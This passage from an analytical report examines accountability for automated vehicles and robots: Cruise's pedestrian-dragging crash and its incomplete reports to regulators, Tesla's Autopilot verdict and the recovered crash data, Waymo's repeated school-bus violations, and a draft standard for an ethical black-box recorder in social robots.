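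| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger an immediate stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | Taxi comes to rest | 0 |

Exponent concluded that the taxi might not have been able to avoid hitting her, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have either. Still, the taxi sped up by 1.5 mph after the Nissan struck her. Its software had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan but did not predict that she might end up in the taxi's lane.

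The dragging was much less excusable. The software located the impact using the objects it had been tracking just beforehand. The taxi's lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the crash as a side collision, for which its rules were to pull over rather than make an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the lane edge. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

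A person could not have approved the braking in a quarter of a second, but a car that has stopped after a collision can often wait for approval before pulling over, although it may obstruct traffic. Cruise had remote assistants in Arizona who could have looked at the scene, but the taxi started moving again before one of them could intervene. It might have gone up to 100 feet if the wheel-speed mismatch had not stopped it. Cruise later changed the software so that the car would stay still in this situation, which would also leave time for a person to approve any further movement.

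### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise's employees worked out what had happened within hours. At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, told colleagues that the taxi had apparently moved with the woman underneath. He had deduced this from data sent to the remote assistants. The full record, a 45-second video from nine cameras, had been available since 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until 6:28. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the first briefings with officials that morning.

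The table combines Quinn Emanuel's account with the timeline in notes on its report by Luu, a software engineer.

| 3 October | Audience | Did Cruise mention the dragging? | Full video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | No | Cut out before the second movement; Cruise sent a copy at 1:40 p.m. |
| 11:30 a.m. | California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and highway patrol | No | Disputed; Cruise uploaded a copy on 13 October |
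| About 12:30 p.m. | CPUC, by phone | No | Cruise's employee says he offered to play it, the CPUC's analyst says he did not; Cruise sent a copy on 19 October |
| 2:37 p.m. | NHTSA, written report | No | Already sent |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transport, police and fire officials | Only when they asked | Played several times without trouble |

Cruise planned to play the video and wait for questions, but Wood's home internet connection kept failing during the briefings. None of his colleagues told the regulators what they had missed, although a deputy general counsel had described the second movement as the "Biggest issue candidly" in notes from the meeting to prepare for NHTSA. Two employees later told Quinn Emanuel they had heard that a participant in the DMV meeting was relieved that officials had not noticed the dragging.

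This plan would have fallen short of accountability in Bovens's sense even if the connection had worked, because Cruise offered regulators a recording and left them to find the conduct that needed explaining. Some DMV officials may have looked away in shock when the Nissan hit the woman. When the video played properly that afternoon, the city officials noticed the second movement and asked about it. The DMV said it learned of the movement from another government agency, so it helped that Cruise had to brief several agencies.

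Cruise was even less open with the press. Its executives were legitimately trying to correct early reports that blamed the taxi and left out the Nissan. But the company kept telling reporters that the taxi had stopped immediately after the impact, hours after senior managers knew it had not. It also showed them a video that ended before the dragging. The public first learned of the dragging from a Forbes article on 6 October, which quoted a local politician.

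It is harder to say whether Cruise meant to deceive its regulators. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish this, partly because Cruise had sent NHTSA the complete video the same day. Sending the video is good evidence against a plan to hide the dragging from NHTSA altogether. But Cruise was paying for the review, and the firm did not interview any regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. That admission, which concerned the written report, carries more weight than the law firm's earlier finding, although a company may accept such terms to avoid a trial.

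Luu argues that behaviour the law firm condemned is normal at technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most of them would have been. If so, other companies that hold the only full record of a crash may be less open about it than Cruise was.

### Penalties for the crash and for the account of it

Most of the official penalties were for what Cruise said, or failed to say, about the crash.

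| Consequence | For the taxi's behaviour | For Cruise's account |
|---|---|---|
| DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits, 24 October 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Recall of 950 driving systems, November 2023 | Yes | No |
| Cruise offers the CPUC $75,000 to settle, January 2024 | No | Yes |
| NHTSA civil penalty of $1.5 million, September 2024 | No | Yes |
| Criminal fine of $500,000, November 2024 | No | Yes |

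The suspension did the most immediate damage, and the DMV gave two grounds for it. The taxi's behaviour raised concerns about how Cruise's other cars would respond to an injured pedestrian, and Cruise's failure to disclose the pull-over had made it harder for the agency to judge whether the cars were safe. Either ground might have been enough, so nobody can say how much of the suspension was a penalty for the crash.

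The chief executive and other senior managers resigned, according to OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). Eleven employees with some involvement in the briefings left the company. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi service. It cited cost and growing competition, not the crash, though the crash and its aftermath had set the business back by more than a year. Humanoid Liability's *Cruise Robotaxi Shutdown*, an anonymous web page, puts Cruise's settlement with the injured woman at $8 million to $12 million. If that is right, Cruise paid her at least four times as much as it paid in federal fines.

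The slow disclosure also delayed the repair. On the afternoon after the crash, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether the company should ground its fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive and chief operating officer refused because they thought the data did not justify a shutdown, and the chief executive called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". Driverless taxis with the same fault kept carrying passengers in San Francisco for three weeks, until the DMV suspended Cruise's permits. Cruise paused its driverless service in other cities a few days later, and then recalled the software. A regulator who had understood the video on 3 October could have pressed for these steps much sooner.

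### NHTSA's Standing General Order

The $1.5 million penalty came under the Standing General Order, which NHTSA issued in June 2021. The order requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system, or a Level 2 driver-assistance system such as Tesla's Autopilot, was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. It doesn't require approval before a company puts such a system on the road. It is meant to help NHTSA learn of failures that otherwise only the company might know about.

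At the time of the Cruise crash, NHTSA's reporting order required a company to file a first report within a day of learning about a crash and an update on the tenth day. If the company later received materially new information, it had to file another update by the middle of the following month. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, each report had to include a written description of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise assigned the reports to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging when he filed the first one. The ten-day report, filed on 11 October, repeated the first report's description, which omitted the dragging. Cruise corrected it on 3 November, after GM urged it to.

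As part of the settlement, Cruise checked its earlier reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. It also had to give NHTSA regular reports on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations for at least two years. This was a sensible way to turn a penalty into continuing oversight, but GM abandoned the robotaxi business less than three months later.

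NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025. The law firm Sidley writes in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that the amendment keeps the order's basic structure but significantly eases some reporting duties.

| | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First report of a serious crash | Within one day | Within five days |
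| Level 2 crashes to report | Death, hospital treatment, injured or struck road user outside a car, airbag deployment, or a vehicle towed away | The same, but not if towing is the only reason |
| Minor damage involving automated driving | Any property damage | Only above $1,000 |

The government said it aimed to streamline reporting, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). *Federal Government Announces Less Stringent Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (Automotive Service Association, 2025) highlights the exemption for minor crashes. Raising the damage threshold saves work, but it also means NHTSA won't receive reports of some small failures it might learn from before a serious one. The longer deadline is easier to defend, since a company can investigate more in five days than in one. But it would not have solved the problem at Cruise, where the second report was as incomplete as the first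 although more than 100 people knew the facts.

NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to keep three things confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions its system was designed for, and the written description of the crash. An outsider would most need these to judge the software. Cruise left the description incomplete, and nobody outside NHTSA can notice such an omission when the description is withheld.

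The published totals are also a poor basis for comparing companies. NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash with different details. The reports omit the number of miles each company's cars drove, so they do not give a crash rate. A manufacturer whose cars automatically send it crash data will learn of and report more crashes than one whose cars do not.

### Benavides v. Tesla

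On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, according to the Insurance Journal (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

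The Model S recorded the crash in detail. According to the plaintiffs' evidence, within about three minutes of the crash the car sent Tesla's servers a single file containing camera video and data from its sensors and controls, then deleted its own copy. The police and later the plaintiffs tried to get the data, but for years Tesla said it did not have the file.

The plaintiffs' experts went back to the car, copied the memory of its Autopilot computer and looked for traces of deleted data. Deleting a file generally removes the computer's reference to it and marks the space as free, so some of the contents can survive until the computer writes something else there. The experts recovered data from the crash and evidence that the car had sent the file to Tesla. Tesla then found its copy. The plaintiffs accused the company of hiding or losing evidence. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had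 honestly not thought the data were there.

Both sides could use the data, which showed that Autopilot was on as the car approached the intersection and that McGee was pressing the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's control of the car's speed. The plaintiffs argued that the system had detected the SUV and a person beside it but had not warned McGee or braked. Tesla argued that McGee was speeding, was not looking at the road and had caused the crash himself.

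An ordinary EDR would have supplied only the speed and pedal positions, which were evidence against the driver. An investigator who could read the EDR but not Tesla's file would have had a one-sided record, like the cabin video in Tempe. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) would not have supplied the missing evidence either, because it records only whether the person or the system is driving.

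The plaintiffs relied on the crash data and also argued that Tesla had misled drivers about what Autopilot could do. Tesla had staged the footage for a 2016 promotional video. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the video's opening text said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, and the judge mentioned the video in the ruling that sent the case to trial.

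On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was $43 million, which implies total losses of about $130 million, and that the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. *Benavides v. Tesla*, written from a defendant's perspective by the law firm WSHB, calls the verdict the first in the US to hold Tesla liable for a wrongful death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

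Tesla's lawyers said the plaintiffs had invented a story blaming the car when the driver, McGee, had accepted responsibility "from day one", according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million in Autopilot crash*. McGee's admission is strong evidence that he was careless, and the jury assigned him most of the blame. But he could not have known what the car's software had detected, so his admission could not show that the software was blameless.

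Shavell's rule sets damages at the harm divided by the chance of liability (q), which gives one way to judge the size of the award. The rule would justify raising $43 million to $243 million if q were about 18 per cent. The jury did not make this calculation, and punitive damages are also meant to punish. But q may be low in a case like this, where the plaintiffs had to recover a deleted file to get the manufacturer's data.

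### The appeal

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, the Chamber, two insurance and tort-reform groups, and a technology trade association have asked the court to reverse the judgment. Electrek reports that the Florida attorney general's office has also sided with Tesla, and that a state bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March.

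The plaintiffs answered in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla again asked the court to vacate the verdict, blaming McGee's recklessness rather than any defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

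If Tesla wins the appeal, it may never pay for its part in the crash, even though a jury has seen the data. The data would still have been useful, because the plaintiffs would know much more about the crash than Tesla first told them. In Bovens's terms, Tesla has already had to answer questions and face a judgement, and the appeal will decide the consequences.

### Getting the record out of the company

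In both cases, someone outside the company had to obtain and understand the record before it could be used against the company. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash, but the Florida jury in the Tesla case, which began in federal court in 2021, reached its verdict more than six years after the crash.

The outcomes differed mainly because Cruise needed a permit, which let the DMV demand the video and stop the cars without first proving in court that they had caused a particular injury. Tesla did not need a comparable permit to sell a car with Autopilot, because a human driver was supposed to supervise it. The plaintiffs had to rely on a lawsuit, in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other. This works well when both sides know a document exists, but much less well when the company says it has nothing to hand over.

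The Standing General Order would now require Tesla to report a crash like the one in Key Largo, because it involved a death. But it would not require Tesla to give the victims the video, and Tesla could ask NHTSA to keep its description of the crash confidential. The Driver Privacy Act would not help the victims much either, because it covers the EDR but not a separate file on the manufacturer's servers.

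The plaintiffs were also lucky that the Autopilot computer still held traces of the file years later. If the computer had overwritten those traces, or if someone had scrapped the car, the plaintiffs might never have proved that Tesla had the data. A car could avoid this risk by keeping its own copy after a serious crash, along with a readable log of everything it had sent to the manufacturer. Police and crash victims would then know what to ask for, and a court could check the manufacturer's answer. The log would be most useful alongside a legal duty to disclose the data, which some European laws now impose.

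## Waymo and school buses: whether reviewing incidents stopped them recurring

In 2025, driverless taxis from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began illegally passing school buses in Austin, Texas. Texas drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a folding stop sign, is extended. The school district could prove the violations without Waymo's data because its buses have cameras. Waymo traced some of the violations to a software fault and corrected it in every affected car by mid-November 2025, but one of its cars passed a stopped bus as late as March 2026.

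Waymo should find it unusually easy to learn from incidents. Its cars share one software system and it owns all of them, so it can install a correction without waiting for customers to visit a dealer.

### A fault that arrived in an update

The fault had also spread through the fleet because the cars were easy to update. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had features to stop them blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path. The fix made the cars prioritise staying stopped for a bus with active signals over getting out of its way.

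The dates below come mainly from the recall report, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) and a letter from Austin ISD's lawyers, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 August 2025 | School year begins in Austin; bus cameras film the first violation within days |
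| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring picks up the first known case of the fault; a car in Atlanta drives around a stopped bus |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an inquiry into the Atlanta incident |
| 29 October | Austin district, with 12 violations on record, writes to Waymo |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages; five more violations in Austin |
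| 20 November | District demands that Waymo stop driving during school-bus hours |
| 1 December | First Austin violation after Waymo finished installing the fix |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 cars |
| 11 December – 14 January 2026 | Five more violations in Austin |
| 25 March | Another violation, which the NTSB adds to its investigation |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a "recall query" into whether the fix was adequate |

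The remedy in the December recall was the November software update, which Waymo had finished installing three weeks earlier, so the recall did not change any car. The update and the recall were one fix, although *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, by the safety researcher Koopman, described them as two promises. Filing the recall still mattered because it put Waymo's explanation on the public record and gave NHTSA a specific remedy to check.

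### Who noticed first

Cameras on the school buses recorded the problem first. They send footage of suspected violations to a contractor, BusPatrol, whose staff discard the weak cases. District police review the rest and post a citation to the car's registered owner, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026). Waymo is the registered owner of these cars, so it received the evidence against them. By October, people at the district had realised that the citations formed a pattern, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

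Waymo says it found the fault while analysing a rise in the rate at which its cars passed buses. It decided on the fix a day after the district's first letter, but its engineers had begun the analysis earlier that month, so Waymo's own monitoring contributed to the fix.

NHTSA learned of the problem from the news, after a phone video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around a school bus while students were getting off. It opened its inquiry with that single incident and no reports from the manufacturer. Crash-reporting rules did not cover the incident because there had been no crash. The agency correctly inferred that the fleet, then driving about two million miles a week, had probably done the same elsewhere.

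Bus video can show that a car passed and whether children were nearby, but not why the car moved. Investigators need the car's logs for that, and sometimes the records of Waymo's remote staff. On 12 January 2026, according to the NTSB, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

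The bus camera would have recorded much the same violation as in October, but the cause was different. This car had stopped and sent a question to a human assistant before moving, which is close to prior approval, but the assistant gave the wrong answer. Changing how the software ranks priority vehicles could not have prevented that. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so it is unclear why the assistant made the mistake.

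### Counting violations before and after

FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the first 19 violations happened between 19 August and 14 November. According to the district's letter, five of them happened after 5 November, when Waymo told the district that software updates were in place. Later news reports and the NTSB give the dates of the next six.

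| Period | Violations in Austin | Calendar weeks | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix (19 August – 4 November) | 14 | 11.1 | 1.3 |
| During installation (5–17 November) | 5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| After the fix (18 November – 14 January) | 6 | 8.3 | 0.7 |

The five violations during installation are weak evidence that the update was not working, though the district treated them as proof. The rollout began on 5 November and took 12 days, so some cars were still running the old software. Waymo's letter was misleading if it implied that the whole fleet had the fix.

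The violations after 17 November are harder to dismiss. The weekly rate was half what it had been before Waymo completed the fix, but the period included the Thanksgiving and winter holidays, when buses hardly run. If the holidays took up three of the eight weeks, the rate fell from about 1.5 violations per school week to 1.1. At the old rate, the cameras would have recorded about eight violations in those school weeks, and chance alone would produce six or fewer about one time in three. These numbers are too small to show whether the fix reduced violations. Waymo was also expanding its service area in Austin, so its cars may have been meeting more buses.

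Waymo's figures suggest that the fix could only have been partial. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November. At least seven of the 19 Austin violations must therefore have had some other cause, or one that Waymo had not identified. The recall report came out after the 1 December violation but does not include it among the 12. The district police chief, quoted in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, said the bus in that incident had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute before the car passed.

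Later evidence from Austin is more favourable. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo said it had received no citations since March, a period of about 20 school weeks, excluding the summer holiday. At one violation a week, Waymo would have received about 20 citations, so something had very probably improved, provided the district was still issuing citations as before. But the improvement came months after the November 2025 fix, and Waymo has not said publicly which change produced it.

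NHTSA's count looks worse for Waymo, because the agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the filing keeps the total confidential, and that opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

Most of the incidents came after the fix, which shows that the problem persisted but not that the rate rose. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo completed the fix. Almost a year then passed before the query, including perhaps 35 school weeks. If NHTSA counted incidents over that whole period, the weekly number could have fallen by almost three-quarters and most incidents would still have come after the fix.

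To measure how well the fix worked, investigators would need to divide violations by the number of times Waymo's cars encountered a stopped school bus. NHTSA requested that number for each car in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), with a deadline of 20 January 2026, but no answer is public. Waymo says its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week and do better than people (Education Week, 2026). Dividing the Austin violations by that figure would understate the violation rate there, because the figure covers every city Waymo serves.

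### Compared with human drivers

By mid-January the district had issued more than 7,000 citations that school year, 24 of them to Waymo. That is about 0.3 per cent, but Waymo's share of the traffic around buses is unknown, so nobody can tell whether its cars did better or worse than human drivers.

An assistant chief of the district's police told FOX 7 Austin that about 98 per cent of drivers cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation, whereas Waymo kept getting them. This comparison is unfair as a measure of risk, because a fleet meets far more buses than one motorist does, and many motorists would have avoided a second citation without learning anything. It is still a reasonable complaint about learning, because Waymo could use each citation to correct every car, while only the motorist who receives a citation learns from it.

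Waymo changed the software in about 3,000 cars within 12 days. No driver-training scheme can match that reach. The truck fleets that coached their drivers had to do it one person at a time, and some managers barely tried. Drivers can also forget or ignore coaching, whereas the software change will stay in place unless a later release undoes it, just as the August release disrupted behaviour that had previously worked.

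The disadvantage of reviewing incidents afterwards is that Waymo learned from mistakes its cars made around children travelling to school. On 14 November a car stopped while a student crossed in front of it, then drove on before the student was out of the road. *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (The Independent, 2026) reports that cameras had recorded at least 22 violations by early January, with children visible in seven of the videos. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault, and said its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That ability makes a collision less likely, but the law requires cars to stop because a child may step out from behind the bus, where no sensor can detect them.

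### The dispute over suspending service

On 20 November the district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee they would obey the law. The district repeated the demand on 4 December, after the twentieth violation. A district spokesperson told Community Impact (2025) that Waymo "disagreed with our risk assessment and refused to cease operations".

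Waymo argued that its updates had meaningfully improved performance and that its cars were safer than human drivers overall. It told CBS News that they had one-twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians as human drivers (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). If that is right, a suspension could put children at more risk by replacing robotaxi trips with human driving. But the figure averages over all kinds of driving, so it does not show how the cars compared with human drivers around stopped school buses while the cars had a known fault there.

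No one in Austin could order Waymo to stop service during school bus hours. Texas forbids its cities to regulate autonomous vehicles (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The school district could issue $300 citations, but 24 of those total $7,200, too little to deter a company of Waymo's size. NHTSA's director of defects investigation asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to stop service during those hours, but did not tell it to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The federal information request carried penalties of up to $27,874 a day for failing to answer the questions, not for passing buses. The NTSB cannot order a company to do anything, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

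Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) show that the company did restrict its cars quickly when it found other faults in 2026.

| | School buses | Flooded roads | Freeway construction zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted action | Rising rate of passing stopped buses | One empty car slowed but did not stop for flood water | Seven cars drove into closed lanes in one day |
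| Restriction on driving | None listed | Same day, 20 April | Next day, 19 May |
| Software fix | 5–17 November 2025 | Still in development on 6 May | 16–29 June |
| Normal driving resumed | Never stopped | Not by 6 May | From 25 June |

Two differences between the cases partly explain Waymo's choices. When Waymo restricted freeway driving in May, it did not yet know the root causes, but by the end of October it knew of a specific fault behind the bus violations and had a fix. Avoiding freeways is also easier than giving up more than eight hours of every school day.

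### When to stop instead of patching

A company can reasonably patch its software without pausing operations when it understands the cause of a failure, can test the fix before release, and could accept one more failure if the fix didn't work. At the end of October, Waymo met the first two conditions for at least one cause, but it did not meet the third, because one more failure could have killed a child.

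Waymo was right to install the fix gradually, because an update had caused the fault and another could have introduced a new one. But until 17 November it knowingly ran some unrepaired cars while children were boarding buses. It could have kept each of those cars off the road during school-bus hours until it had the new software. Such a short restriction, limited to the unrepaired cars, would have caused little disruption.

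The case for a pause became much stronger on 1 December. A violation by a repaired car meant that either the fix had failed or the cars had another fault, and Waymo needed to find out which before it could say the risk was gone. Short of a full suspension, Waymo could have avoided streets with bus stops at pick-up times, put safety operators back in the cars, or made the cars wait for a bus to leave regardless of what a remote assistant told them.

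Incidents can recur if a pause ends too early. In April 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving after six incidents in which its cars drove past signs closing ramps for construction. It lifted the restriction after improving the cars' response to closures, but in May seven cars entered construction lanes by driving between cones.

Testing could not provide the guarantee the district demanded, because no number of trials can prove that a car will never illegally pass a stopped school bus. Trials can show that violations have become rarer, but only if there are many of them. Suppose cars had wrongly passed 1 in every 1,000 stopped buses. Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation to be 95 per cent confident that the rate had fallen. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars, according to School Transportation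 News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The test could help engineers check whether the cars misread particular lights, but it was far too small to show that violations had become rare, and more violations followed.

Waymo could measure how well its new software performs without involving more children by replaying recorded encounters with school buses in simulation. Replays would not test the remote assistants, so Waymo would also need to show the assistants recordings of stopped buses and check how often they gave the wrong answer.

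## The ethical black box for social robots and its staged accident investigations

Officials in Austin used school bus cameras to prove what Waymo's cars had done, without needing the company's data. When a robot harms someone at home, the only witness may be the person it harmed. The ethical black box (EBB) is a proposed recorder that would store a robot's sensor data, movements and decisions for investigators. Researchers in Bristol and Oxford have published a draft standard for it and tried it out in three staged investigations. The results suggest that such a record is useful, but they cannot show how much it adds, and outside workplaces it is often unclear who would read it.

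### Why the black box is "ethical"

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed giving robots the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. Alan Winfield is a roboticist at the University of the West of England, and Marina Jirotka is a computer scientist at Oxford. They argued that investigators would need the device to discover how and why a robot had caused an accident, and that people were unlikely to trust robots without it. Winfield later wrote that the law should require one in all robots and some AI systems, in UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*

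In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) call the recorder "ethical" because they consider it irresponsible to deploy a social robot without one. They define a social robot as one designed to interact with people, such as a care robot. The recorder does not judge whether the robot behaved well.

In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), an early description of the recorder, the word "ethical" has a second meaning. The paper discusses robots with an "ethical governor", a program that applies moral rules to the robot's choices. The recorder would store the governor's internal states so that an investigator could find out exactly why the governor had made a wrong decision. The 2022 draft has no separate field for such a governor.

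The case for acting soon relies on a forecast by Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, that social robots will have more accidents per robot than factory robots do. Factory robots usually work behind safety cages, and their operators are trained. Social robots work close to children and frail people in cluttered homes, and their users may have had no more preparation than a vacuum cleaner requires. The researchers also count psychological harm, such as a user coming to believe that a robot cares about them. The argument is sensible, but nobody has the figures to test it. Apart from accidents with cars and surgical robots, the only non-industrial injury they cite is a child's bruised leg, which they knew about from a newspaper report.

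### What the draft standard stores

The 2022 draft is the first version of an open, royalty-free standard. It describes a software recorder that runs either alongside the robot's control program or as a separate process connected to the robot over a network. The recorder keeps three types of record.

| Type | How many | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Meta data | One | Robot's name and manufacturer, contact details of a responsible person, recorder's version |
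| Data data | One | Number of robot data records, dates and times of the oldest and newest, position of the next |
| Robot data | As many as fit | Movements, sensor readings, sound, images, commands, replies and decisions |

When the memory is full, the recorder writes the next robot data record over the oldest one. Unlike a car's event data recorder (EDR), the recorder in the draft has no trigger threshold, so it captures near misses that a car's recorder would discard. However, nothing locks the records after an accident, and a robot that keeps running will gradually erase them.

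Data must flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot affect the robot's behavior. In practice this separation may be incomplete. The draft lets the two programs share a computer, in which case one failure could stop both. In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), Winfield expected the recorder to request data from small e-puck robots over a network, so the robots would have to respond to it. A stricter design would have the robot send its data without a request.

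For motors and joints, the draft has separate fields for the position the controller ordered and the position the part reached. Other fields hold microphone clips, camera stills, the text of a user's commands and the robot's replies. The decision field holds a numeric code and, optionally, a reason. The table shows an invented record in the draft's format, for a small two-wheeled robot with a chair on its right.

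| Field | Content | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| Record type and size | Robot data, 20 fields, 260 characters | 18 |
| Recorder's date and time | 3 March 2026, 14:05:22.000 | 30 |
| Robot's own time | 14:05:21.9 | 14 |
| Wheel positions ordered | Left 40°, right 90° | 32 |
| Wheel positions reached | Left 40°, right 15° | 32 |
| Battery | 81 | 7 |
| Eight infrared sensors | Object close on the right | 80 |
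| Decision and reason | Turn left: "obstacle on right" | 27 |
| Wi-Fi | Connected | 8 |
| Checksum | Eight hexadecimal characters | 12 |

The robot correctly decided to turn left, which required its right wheel to turn further than its left. But the right wheel turned only 15 degrees, so the robot swung towards the chair. An investigator with this record would look for a jammed wheel before suspecting the software. Without the wheel positions the robot had ordered, the record would show only that it had decided to turn left and then gone right.

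A manufacturer could follow the draft and store nothing about what its robot did. In a robot data record, the draft requires only the size, the dates and times, and the checksum. Every field for movements, sensors, sound, images and decisions is optional, presumably because robots have different parts. It would be better to require each field whenever the robot has the corresponding part.

### How long the memory lasts

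The sample record is 260 bytes. The draft suggests writing movement and sensor records every 2 seconds, and images every 10 seconds or less often. The example image is 307,200 bytes, and the draft stores images as hexadecimal text, which doubles their size. The estimates below use these figures. The last row assumes continuous sound at 16,000 samples a second, with two bytes per sample, also stored as hexadecimal text.

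| What the recorder stores | Data per day | 1 GB lasts | 32 GB lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample record every 2 seconds | 11 MB | 89 days | 7.8 years |
| The same, plus an image every 10 seconds | 5.3 GB | 4.5 hours | 6 days |
| The same, plus continuous sound | 10.9 GB | 2.2 hours | 2.9 days |

Images and movement records share one sequence in the draft, so the images would displace months of small records about what the robot did. Keeping images in a separate part of the memory would solve this. The longer history would be especially useful for investigating psychological harm, which may develop over weeks, and would be less intrusive than weeks of pictures from somebody's home.

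The draft's default of sampling movements every 2 seconds might suit a slow e-puck, but it would miss most of a fall or a collision with a moving arm. In Tempe, only 1.2 seconds passed between Uber's software registering an emergency and the impact. Current research robots also produce data much faster than the draft would save it. The arm on the reference robot in *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) exchanges data with its controller 1,000 times a second, so the default would save one reading in 2,000. Limited memory is not a good reason for such a low rate, because 1 GB would last more than four days without images even if the recorder wrote the sample record ten times a second.

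### Accidental corruption and deliberate changes

Every record ends with a checksum, a short code calculated from the rest of the record. If a memory fault changes a character, recalculating the checksum will almost certainly produce a different code. The draft specifies a 64-bit hash but allows only eight hexadecimal characters, which hold 32 bits. Those 32 bits are still enough to catch accidental damage, since a random error would go unnoticed about once in 4.3 billion times.

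The checksum does not protect the record from deliberate tampering. It is non-cryptographic and uses no secret key, so anyone who can edit the file can also recalculate the checksum. In the sample record, someone at the manufacturer could change the right wheel's 15 degrees to 90, update the checksum and remove all sign of the jammed wheel. A cryptographic hash alone would not prevent this, because the same person could recalculate that too. An investigator needs to compare the record with something that person could not have changed.

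Several designs from 2026 make changes to a log detectable. A common method is to include a cryptographic hash of each record in the next one, so that changing any record breaks the chain. *Traceable World State* (2026), which describes a log for robots, calls its log tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, because someone could replace the whole log and calculate a new, unbroken chain. An investigator can detect such a replacement with a digital signature, a timestamp from a trusted service, or an independent copy of an earlier hash. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording AI agents, adds trusted timestamps and has independent witnesses co-sign its checkpoints.

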